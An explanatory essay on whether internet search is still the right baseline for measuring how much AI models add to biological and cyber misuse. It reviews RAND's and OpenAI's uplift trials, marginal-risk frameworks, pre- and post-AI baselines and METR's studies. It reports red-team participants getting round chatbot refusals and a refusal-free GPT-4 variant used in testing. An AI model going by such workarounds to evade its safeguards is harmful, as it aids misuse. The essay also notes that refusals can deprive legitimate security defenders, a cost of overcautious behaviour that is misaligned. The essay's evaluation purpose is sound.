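# Is internet search still the right baseline for judging what AI adds to misuse, now that AI systems act?

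## What the comparison with internet search measures, and where it came from

Companies and governments that decide how far to restrict AI chatbots such as ChatGPT need to judge how much a given model helps people do harm. A common way is to compare the model with internet search. Researchers give some people a chatbot and a web browser, give others only the browser, set everyone the same task, and measure how much better the people with the chatbot do. If the gap is small, the model has added little to what a would-be wrongdoer already had.

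Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to pick the lock on a front door. Hobbyists have published the same explanation in books and videos for decades, and a burglar can find it in a minute with a search engine, so blocking the chatbot's answer would leave roughly as many burglaries as before. To measure how much danger the chatbot adds, researchers have to subtract what the search engine already supplied.

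### The vocabulary

Researchers call what remains after that subtraction uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The condition without the system is the baseline. If people in that condition may use web search and public sources but no AI model, it is an internet-only baseline. The baseline stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the AI system not been available. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a particular person, because the same person cannot both use the system and not use it. Trials therefore assign people at random to work with or without the system. The control group, which works without it, shows roughly how the other participants would have done without it.

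People use the word "uplift" less consistently than this suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists three competing meanings. A paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, ties it to studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's measure involves no human participants, so its figures can't be compared with the results of human trials.

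Marginal risk is a wider idea, meaning the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set it out in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, during a dispute over open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. They asked how much such models raise the risk of misuse beyond closed models or "pre-existing technologies, such as web search on the internet". Their procedure has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Uplift is evidence only for the fourth step. A chatbot might help scammers write better phishing emails and still add little risk, if email filters work equally well on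 text written by humans and by machines.

### Points and multiples

Uplift can be reported as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀, where p₀ is the success rate of the control group and p₁ is the success rate of the people with AI. If, for example, 5% of the control group and 7% of the people with AI manage the task, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 1.4. A writer can make this result sound reassuring by calling it "a gain of two points" or alarming by calling it "1.4 times as likely to succeed".

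The difference and the ratio are both valid. If 1,000 people attempted the task, the difference gives the number of extra successes, 20, and the ratio gives the factor by which the total grows, from 50 to 70. But the same ratio can represent very different increases when baselines differ. A ratio of 1.4 means two more successes per thousand attempts on a base of 0.5%, and two hundred more on a base of 50%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, which is quite likely with a hard task, the ratio is undefined. Readers therefore need both success rates, not just the difference or ratio.

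Because p₀ appears in both formulas, uplift depends on the control group as well as the model. If the control group had a better tool and 7% of them also succeeded, uplift would fall to zero even though the model hadn't changed.

Small differences in the rates of rare events are also very hard to detect. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 7% at the usual significance level. The early studies scored written answers on a scale, which takes fewer people than counting successes, but they were still small, with twelve teams in one and a hundred individuals in the other.

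### A principle and a finding

The phrase "you can just google it" often combines two claims. The first is the principle that we should judge a tool by comparing the outcome with what would happen without it. The second is the empirical finding that the difference was close to zero when researchers compared language models with search. The finding can be false or go out of date even if the principle is sound.

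Kapoor and colleagues applied one procedure to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop and older face-swapping programs already existed, but open models let people with no particular skill produce such images of specific individuals. The comparisons were with tools such as vulnerability scanners and photo editors, and search engines played little part. They add that an analyst may choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones, such as releasing the same model only through a company's own servers.

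They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that these studies did not, on their own, show added risk, which does not mean there was none.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still instructs evaluators to compare a new open release with existing tools and with proprietary models, and it says most evaluations fail to do so systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because other people can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. "No worse than Google" was a measurement of particular models, so it can't be assumed to hold for models that nobody has measured.

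### RAND's exercise

The measurement dates from the winter of 2023–24. By then it was common to argue that the dangerous information AI could provide was already online; Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, had told Politico that "this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online". In January 2024 RAND published an attempt to check this, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They wanted to know whether language models gave hostile groups a "meaningful operational advantage", which they defined as useful information not otherwise readily accessible, so the internet was part of the question from the start.

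Twelve teams of three researchers played the hostile groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model labelled A, and one also had a model labelled B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (without flaws). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational marks (the square root of their product), which lowers the score of lopsided plans. Marks of 5 and 1 give 2.2, for example, compared with 3.0 for marks of 3 and 3.

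| Teams | Number | Average score (1–9) | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these is close. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, with or without a model.

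This result rules out less than it seems to. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their exercise could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which is more than a quarter of the internet-only average, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The test statistic they report for the eight teams with a model implies a 95% interval for the difference from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the data are consistent with a gain of half a point or a loss of a whole point. Scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, partly because some scenarios were harder than others.

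In the chat logs, Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The model's safeguards therefore explain some of the null result, but the scores don't show how much. The exercise didn't test a model without safeguards or one retrained to remove them, so it is only weak evidence about open-weight models, whose users can do that retraining.

The third scenario also had three extra teams. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Using a model, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of all fifteen plans. The other team was made up of highly experienced model users, whom the organisers brought in after seeing other teams struggle to get past the refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest of all, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only team in the same scenario.

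The 5.24 doesn't show that a model helps people who know how to use it, mainly because there was no team of similar people with the internet alone. The team also started and finished late, and only four experts marked its plan, outside the formal scoring process, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. From the logs and from talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the academic literature, with little help from the model. The two inexperienced teams had no comparable internet-only team either, so uplift can't be measured for any of the three. The model may have done nothing for the inexperienced teams, or they might have done even worse without it.

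Mouton and colleagues also tested only planning, not the laboratory work that would have to follow, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The press release went further and concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) objected to that conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would help prevent this kind of overstatement because it requires the writer to state the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the counterfactual and the period. In that form, RAND's finding would be roughly that, among twelve teams of researchers writing plans over seven weeks, access to one of two models from summer 2023 changed the average score by −0.22 points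 compared with the internet alone, give or take a point. Any broader claim would need more evidence.

### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published within a week of RAND's release, was a trial with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Everyone answered the same five research questions in a session of at most five hours. Experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with the model's help.

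GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 saved participants no time, and they found the questions no easier with it. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that finding depends on a choice that critics immediately attacked.

The choice was a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs many tests will get some "significant" results by luck, so OpenAI applied the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the trial had assessed total accuracy alone, with no correction. Walsh reports that this was the core of the public criticism.

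The critics' objection was reasonable, given the trial's purpose. OpenAI describes the trial as a tripwire and notes that in tests of dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, however, guards against false alarms. Still, a statistically significant gain of 0.88 would not have shown whether a gain of that size matters. OpenAI tried to address this by counting the answers that scored 8 or more. That number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every question, though again the increase was not statistically significant. Most likely, GPT-4 helped the biologists modestly, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

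The trial cannot show whether the biologists gained more than the students because of their expertise or because they had a more compliant model. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals.

OpenAI said it used the internet as the control because earlier tests had shown that models could produce dangerous information, but not that a person with a model could get more of it than a person with a browser. It made improvement over existing resources one of its three design principles. The control group could use databases, articles, search engines and whatever they already knew, but would be disqualified for using generative AI of any kind, including the AI features that Google was then building into its search. In January 2024,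 the researchers therefore already had to forbid part of the ordinary internet to get an internet-only baseline. If some members of a control group ignore such a ban, they receive part of what the trial is testing, and the measured uplift will usually shrink.

Participants in the trial worked alone and under time limits that no real attacker faces. GPT-4 had neither its browsing tool nor its code tool, which OpenAI thought could make a real difference to the model's usefulness. The questions tested only access to information, not the physical work. OpenAI remarked that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and yet bioterrorism is historically rare, which suggests that laboratory access and expertise are the tighter bottleneck. If so, a better source of information may add little, and a test of information may miss the more important constraint.

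### From answers to steps

In both studies, people typed a question to the model, read the answer, and did the rest themselves. Models now search the web on their own, combine information from several sources, write working code, and carry out steps in other software. A model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter is called an AI agent. OpenAI's 2024 paper mentions a similar system, a model connected to a remotely operated laboratory that carries out parts of the work, but only as a hypothetical case.

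Judgements of the risk have also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the company's high-risk classification for biology, and were particularly concerned about people with little or no scientific training. That classification is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. In a blog post that same week, OpenAI wrote that it did not find it acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how much protection is enough. A year after its own exercise had found no advantage, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that existing models can already guide motivated users. These arguments and forecasts don't replace measurements, some of which come from later trials with internet-only control groups.

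None of this undermines the principle of comparing AI with what would happen without it, but it calls into question the use of a search engine as the comparison. A search engine supplies information, while an agent can also carry out the task. When a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, the user still has to learn the skill and use it at the door, so it is fair to ask whether a video would have taught them as much. If a system opens the lock itself, the user needs no explanation, and it doesn't matter how good the videos are. How much of a harmful task a system can take over varies by field. On a computer the steps are mostly commands, which software can issue as well as a person can. In a laboratory much of the work still depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

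## The case for keeping internet search as the baseline

Defenders of the search comparison accept that AI systems can now do more than answer questions. They argue that the internet already gave attackers many resources, and that the hardest parts of a serious attack come after the research. Analysts who don't account for what the internet already provided will attribute existing dangers to AI.

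Kapoor and colleagues provided the method in 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025; preprint December 2024) applied the same thinking to biology. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on both papers, restated the position in May 2026 with Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Four of the biology paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. The rest came from universities and a research institute.

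### Counting what was there before

The six steps of the 2024 framework come from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. Kapoor and colleagues checked studies against these steps, including a 2023 paper in which Gopal and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future models would give people widespread access to pandemic agents.

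| Step | What the analyst has to settle | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, with which resources | Clear: untrained individuals obtaining dangerous pathogens |
| Existing risk | How the harm could happen without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way | Partial: nothing on controls over raw materials |
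| Evidence of added risk | What the models contribute beyond that | Missing: no comparison with information on the internet |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders could adapt | Missing: proposals for liability and insurance, but no evidence that they would work |
| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Missing: nothing on whether the internet could help attackers in the same way |

A reader can't work out from that paper how much of the danger the models would cause. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their own method gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and that it doesn't cover "unknown unknowns", the harms nobody has thought of yet. The second gap is probably wider for agents than for chatbots, because people have had less time to find out what agents can do.

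Peppin and colleagues checked whether four studies of chatbots' usefulness in planning a biological attack included a group that used only the internet, which they call a "critical baseline". The earliest study, by Soice and colleagues, had no such group. Three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore such a plan, and the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues found the baseline in the other three studies, which were RAND's exercise, OpenAI's trial, and a test that the AI company Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.

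They conclude that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet, but the three studies don't support a conclusion that strong. They report that all three found a non-significant increase, yet their table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear because Anthropic didn't publish enough detail. RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial were also too small to rule out a modest but useful amount of help.

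The other half of Peppin and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the trials. A biological attack starts with an intention, then requires an idea, genetic data, and a living agent that someone must grow, test and release. Information helps mostly in the early stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later ones. They want researchers to study the whole process, and they know of no study that links better access to information with success in the later stages.

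Biosecurity specialists were still making this point in autumn 2026, after models had improved a great deal. Digi24 (2026), a Romanian news site, relayed a Guardian report in which Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that information was only part of the problem, and that practical experience, materials, equipment, testing, large-scale production and dispersal all remained obstacles. Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, compared the situation with nuclear weapons, saying that any physics graduate could sketch a bomb but would have no uranium to put in it. Enikos.gr (2026), a Greek site, summarised a New York Times analysis in which Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged that models such as Claude had so far had a fairly limited net effect on the risk, though he thought models built specifically for biological research could change that.

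### Three premises

The case for search as the baseline has three premises. The answers are already public, finding them takes little effort, and finding them is the step that holds attackers back.

The last premise is hard to reconcile with the other two. If anyone can easily find the answers, finding them can't be what holds people back, and Lentzos and Peppin say more or less outright that it isn't. A search trial still depends on some version of the premise, because it measures only how well people find and use information.

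A little arithmetic shows which version. Let f be the chance that an attacker gets the necessary information, and g the chance of completing everything else once they have it. The chance of success is then

P = f × g.

Suppose f is 90% and g is 1%, so that P is 0.9%. A model that only helps people find information can raise f to 100% at most, which raises P to 1%, or about 1.1 times what it was. The sceptics argue that if the answers are public and easy to find, f is already close to its ceiling, so a better source of information can add little risk. If f were only 10%, the same model could raise P tenfold.

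Suppose a model leaves f unchanged but raises g from 1% to 2%. P doubles, yet a trial that compares only how well people find information would show no uplift. The sceptics' case therefore depends on the claim that finding information is the only step AI can help with, whether or not it is the hard step, and this is the claim worth testing.

### Four abilities

Browsing, synthesis, writing working code and acting through other software affect the premises differently.

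| Ability | The answers are public | Finding them is cheap | AI helps only with finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Unchanged | Weaker for poor searchers | Unchanged |
| Synthesis | Weaker where no single source has the answer | Weaker | Mostly unchanged |
| Writing working code | Weaker where the task needs new code | Unchanged for existing tools | Weaker on computers, mostly unchanged in laboratories |
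| Acting | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fails where the steps are commands to a computer |

A model that browses reads pages that a person with a search engine could have read, so the information it finds was already public, but the model makes it easier to find. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the usual claim that much or all of this information is available to "anyone with above average search capabilities". Many people don't have above-average search capabilities, so their searches take longer or miss things. Browsing models bring them closer to the level of good searchers. OpenAI's trial couldn't measure how much this helps, because its GPT-4 had no browsing tool.

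Every fact in a plan may be public even if the plan itself is not published anywhere. Someone still has to collect the facts, reconcile them and notice what is missing. RAND's exercise suggests that this work matters and is harder than getting access to the documents. Mouton and colleagues attributed the highest-scoring team's success to careful reading of the academic literature, and the lower-scoring teams had the same internet access.

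Kapoor and colleagues fault Gopal's paper for not considering whether models could already advise on novel pathogens, which they note would increase the marginal risk. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, goes further in the analysis that Enikos.gr summarised. He thinks a chatbot can offer a malicious user far more than a web search, because the user can keep asking new questions and get help when something goes wrong. That kind of help starts to go beyond finding information and assist with the work itself. How much it helps is disputed. Wiblin (2026), introducing a podcast interview on the subject, writes that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier is crumbling, but a 2025 laboratory trial found no significant advantage for novices with AI.

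Code differs from most other answers an AI can give because a user can run it without understanding it. Sceptics reply that working code was already widely available online. Kapoor and colleagues count free software as part of the existing risk, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether a break-in would succeed. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that such tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, that anyone could download them, and that defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

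This is a good argument about code that already exists. It is weaker for code written for one particular target, which no website offers for download. It can be hard to tell which kind an AI has produced. In May 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an entire operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that simple operating systems are a common undergraduate project with plenty of public examples, and that Google had not checked whether its agents had copied one. If they had, anyone could have got much the same result from a free download, but if the code was new, a comparison with internet search would not have shown what the agents added.

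Writing the code is part of a cyberattack, so a model that writes it does more than help find information. Code plays a smaller part in laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues mention the possibility of someone using code-writing models to misdirect an automated laboratory, but they found no public experiments on it.

Even if everything an agent uses is public and easy to find, the person using the agent gains something no search engine offers, because they no longer have to read the material or do the work. So the fact that the information is easy to get no longer shows that AI adds little to misuse. The claim that AI helps only with finding information is false wherever the remaining steps are commands to a computer, because an agent can carry them out.

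*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a phishing attack as a series of steps: scanning social media profiles, choosing targets, writing persuasive messages and using the stolen passwords. No step is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's account that combination exists only in the attacker's own code, not in the model. This is true when a person uses a model to write the emails. If the person hands the whole job to an agent, the agent does the combining that they had attributed to the human.

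Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated much of this. In their newsletter, they accept mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. They also concede that their usual reason for expecting AI to change things slowly, that organisations take years to adopt new technology, doesn't apply to attackers. They would put the defences elsewhere, in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

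For now, AI's ability to act changes much less in biology. The conclusion of Peppin and colleagues covers models that lack specialised biological data or abilities and "cannot interact with other stages in the biorisk chain". That includes a chatbot but not an agent connected to laboratory equipment. They describe the risk as a future one, not an immediate one, but say that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

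### A richer internet

Defenders of the baseline can argue that the internet has long supplied much more than answers. It also has ready-made tools, tutorials, and forums where strangers help each other. Before today's image models existed, people used a Telegram bot built on much cruder techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. An analyst who attributed all such images to new models would overcount the new models' contribution by at least 100,000.

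It is also easy to assume that AI made a difference in a particular case because the suspects used it. Digi24 reports that police in India suspected a doctor and several other people of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn about producing ricin, a deadly toxin. It isn't clear whether the answers contributed anything. To call this an AI-enabled plot, an investigator would have to show that the suspects could not have learned as much, or got as far, without those tools.

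The physical steps in an attack also support keeping the baseline. If g is tiny and AI doesn't change it, it makes sense to spend money on the steps that g covers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or tracking dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend both and note that they help whether or not a threat involves AI. A bad baseline would therefore do practical harm by drawing attention to chatbots and away from the points where an attack is easiest to stop.

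Physical difficulty protects least against people who have already overcome it. Lentzos also says in the Guardian report that AI amplifies the expertise a group already has, and the report treats organisations with working laboratories as a more immediate danger than lone amateurs. For such an organisation g is already high, so better information or designs could matter a good deal. Pačesa disagrees and thinks AI would make little difference to anyone who already had the materials and facilities. A trial in which novices search the web provides very little evidence about how much AI would help these organisations.

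The history that Kapoor and Narayanan cite also supports their view less than they suggest. Society did absorb automated hacking tools without extraordinary government controls, but they acknowledge that the transition was painful. For a while attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. So the marginal risk of those tools was high when they were new and fell as defenders caught up. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of AI's marginal risk assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI might upset that balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

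The main objection to the argument from a richer internet is that the trials didn't use one. OpenAI's control group had at most five hours, too little time to post a question on a forum, wait for replies, follow a course of tutorials and practise with a tool. If the real internet is as useful as the sceptics say, their best-known evidence compares AI with a much less useful version of it.

Fixing this flaw would not necessarily help the sceptics. A better-equipped control group should shrink the gaps in the early studies if nothing else changes, but the task was also too narrow. People who only have to write answers get little benefit from a hacking tool, or from an agent that can operate one. Both groups would do better on a wider task, and the early trials don't show which would gain more. Free tools also need capable users. Kapoor and colleagues' reference for Metasploit is a book-length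 guide for professional penetration testers, the people companies hire to break into their systems. A novice with the toolkit and the guide may get nowhere, while an agent may be able to run the toolkit for them.

The sceptics can reply that researchers should then give the control group the tools, the forums and the time, and set a task that ends in a working result. This is consistent with what they have said all along, since Kapoor and colleagues never limited the existing tools to web search. It is a good reply, but it turns "AI adds little to what the internet offers" into a prediction about trials that last weeks and cost far more, and the results of early 2024 can't support that prediction. Researchers would also have to decide which tools the control group gets. Kapoor and colleagues, who were asking what open models add, had already included attack techniques that use closed AI models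 among the existing risks.

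## Which tools the baseline should include: those from before AI, or those of today

Free tools on the internet now include chatbots, some of which run on models that anyone can download. A researcher who wants to give the control group everything an attacker already has must therefore decide whether that includes AI. Kapoor and colleagues included it, but OpenAI leaves out modern AI when it judges how much a new model helps with biological weapons.

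*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on how AI companies describe the risk their models add, names the two choices. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which one they use.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a new model seems to add much to misuse. Suppose 5% of novices complete some harmful task with pre-AI tools, 14% with the best chatbot already on the market, and 16% with a new model. The new model adds 11 percentage points over the pre-AI tools and 2 over the existing chatbot. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs the 11-point figure, while a company that wants to know how much releasing the new model would change it needs the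 2-point figure.

### Fixing the date

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model crosses the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic relevant technical background.

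This is a tougher comparison than the one in OpenAI's 2024 trial, because the hypothetical control group has unlimited access to every kind of tool. The threshold also concerns whether people can make something, not how well they answer questions.

OpenAI doesn't use 2021 throughout. The same document contains several baselines, some with a date and some without.

| Decision | What OpenAI compares the model with |
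|---|---|
| Whether to track a danger at all | Existing tools and resources without frontier AI, with 2021 as the example date |
| High threshold, biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| High threshold, AI self-improvement | The company's own researchers as they worked in 2024 |
| High threshold, cybersecurity | "Existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, with no date |
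| Whether safeguards are sufficient | Among other things, models that other developers have already released |

A fixed baseline year has the advantage of keeping the threshold constant. If a company instead compares each model with the others available at the time, every strong release by a rival makes the next model less likely to count as dangerous. A model that would have needed safeguards one year could go without them the next, even though it would help an attacker just as much. A fixed year also puts results from different years on one scale, so a rise from 11 points to 20 points two years later means that AI has become more useful to wrongdoers.

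In practice, the internet and chatbots are also no longer clearly separate for most people. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so 2021 was the last full year in which they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that AI may unintentionally influence a control group, because search engines increasingly include it and people use it to write online content. Someone who uses a search engine may read an AI-written answer above the links and then click through to an AI-written page. If researchers still call such a group "internet only", they are using a post-AI baseline without having chosen it.

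Chatbots are also searching the web more often. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. On all four services, the share of replies that involved a web search had risen over time. Given the same 1,000 prompts, a recent OpenAI model searched the web on 140 and a recent Anthropic model on 825. In a trial run today without special precautions, both the control group and the AI group would probably be using a search engine and a language model, in different proportions.

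*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the term contamination for what happens when a control group gets hold of the thing on trial. It can happen at second hand, for instance when an employee with AI shares AI-written templates with colleagues who are supposed to work without it. The effect on the result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let c be the share of the control group that uses AI anyway, and suppose these people do as well as the people who are allowed to use it. The control group's success rate is then (1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁, and the measured uplift is

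(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀).

Suppose the true rate is 5% without AI and 15% with it, but 40% of the control group gets the same help from AI in search. The trial then reports a difference of 6 points instead of 10. If AI spreads further into search each year, the same model will look less dangerous each time the trial is repeated, although it gives as much help as before. Supporters of a post-AI baseline would reply that 6 is the right answer, because that is what the model adds to the internet people actually have. This is fair, as long as the researchers say that this is what they measured.

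### Rebuilding 2021

The obvious objection to a 2021 baseline is that researchers can't recruit a control group from that year, so they have to build one or estimate how it would have performed.

Researchers can approximate a pre-AI baseline by taking AI away from people today. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests keeping the control group off certain search engines and websites, or finding other workarounds. It also points out that control patients in drug trials usually can't buy the drug, while people in an AI trial can go home and use a commercial chatbot. Published trials have varied in how strictly they police this. Blocking websites also doesn't remove AI-written text from the pages that remain available. An archived copy of the 2021 web would solve that problem, but participants couldn't post new questions on its forums and get answers.

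People have changed along with the web, and the best measurement of this comes from software development. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on a random selection of tasks. AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. As before, the developers wrote down each task they planned to do, and only then learned whether they could use AI for it.

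By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which the trial forbade AI.

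The resulting bias can be large. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on six of them and eight hours on each of the other four, or 38 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 6 hours out of 60, or 10% instead of 38%. METR measured time savings of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, and both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

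Reluctance to work without AI was one cause. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Misuse trials would avoid part of this problem. Their organisers usually set the tasks, so participants can't hold back those on which AI would help most. METR lists fixed tasks among its possible remedies, along with shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay. But recruitment would still be a problem, because the people who rely most on AI are the least likely to agree to spend several weeks without it, and they may also be the ones it helps most.

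Those who do agree to work without AI know that they are missing something. Some may lose heart and try less, which makes AI look more helpful than it is, while others may try harder to prove a point, which makes it look less helpful. *Principles and Guidelines* calls these effects resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry. Students who have written every essay with a chatbot may also be worse at searching the literature than students were in 2021. If so, a control group from 2026 will do worse than one from 2021 would have, and the trial will overstate what AI adds. METR's errors mostly lowered its estimate, but these could raise or lower a trial's estimate, so researchers can't simply adjust the result upwards.

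*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines the baseline as the risk without language models and estimates it from history instead of testing participants. Analysts break a scenario into steps and use past frequencies, incident reports and case studies to put a number on each, and an expert in the field reviews the scenario. They then estimate how much language models would change the numbers. This avoids the risk that people in a control group will use a chatbot. But the method needs enough past incidents, so it suits common computer crimes much better than biological attacks, and its results are expert estimates rather than measurements.

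A 2021 baseline also leaves out changes other than AI. Since then, researchers have published new methods, and laboratory equipment and ordinary software have improved. If we compare a novice in 2026 with a chatbot to a novice in 2021 without one, we attribute the effects of all these changes to the chatbot. A cleaner comparison gives both groups everything else available today and withholds only AI from one of them. Trials try to do roughly this, but the phrase "tools available in 2021" describes a different baseline.

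People also differ on when the pre-AI period ended. The paper that named the two baselines gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline. By the summer of 2023, though, GPT-4 and the two models that RAND tested were already on sale. Some AI existed even in 2021, including GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

These difficulties matter most when the effect is small. A model that takes novices from almost certain failure to frequent success will cross the threshold however researchers reconstruct the 2021 baseline. But if a model raises their success rate by only two or three percentage points, whether it crosses the threshold may depend on details of the reconstruction that nobody can check.

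### The best alternative available now

For a decision about releasing a single model, the correct baseline includes today's AI tools, because they will be available whether or not the company releases its model. Rivals sell chatbots and anyone can download open-weight models, so a would-be attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. When model A in RAND's study refused questions, its users went back to Google, and today they could also try other chatbots.

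Restrictions can also harm defenders, because the people who ask a model about security flaws include the staff who have to fix them. A central part of OpenAI's plan for cyber defence is to get the best cyber-capable models to trusted defenders quickly. Even if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal may still deprive a hospital's security team of it.

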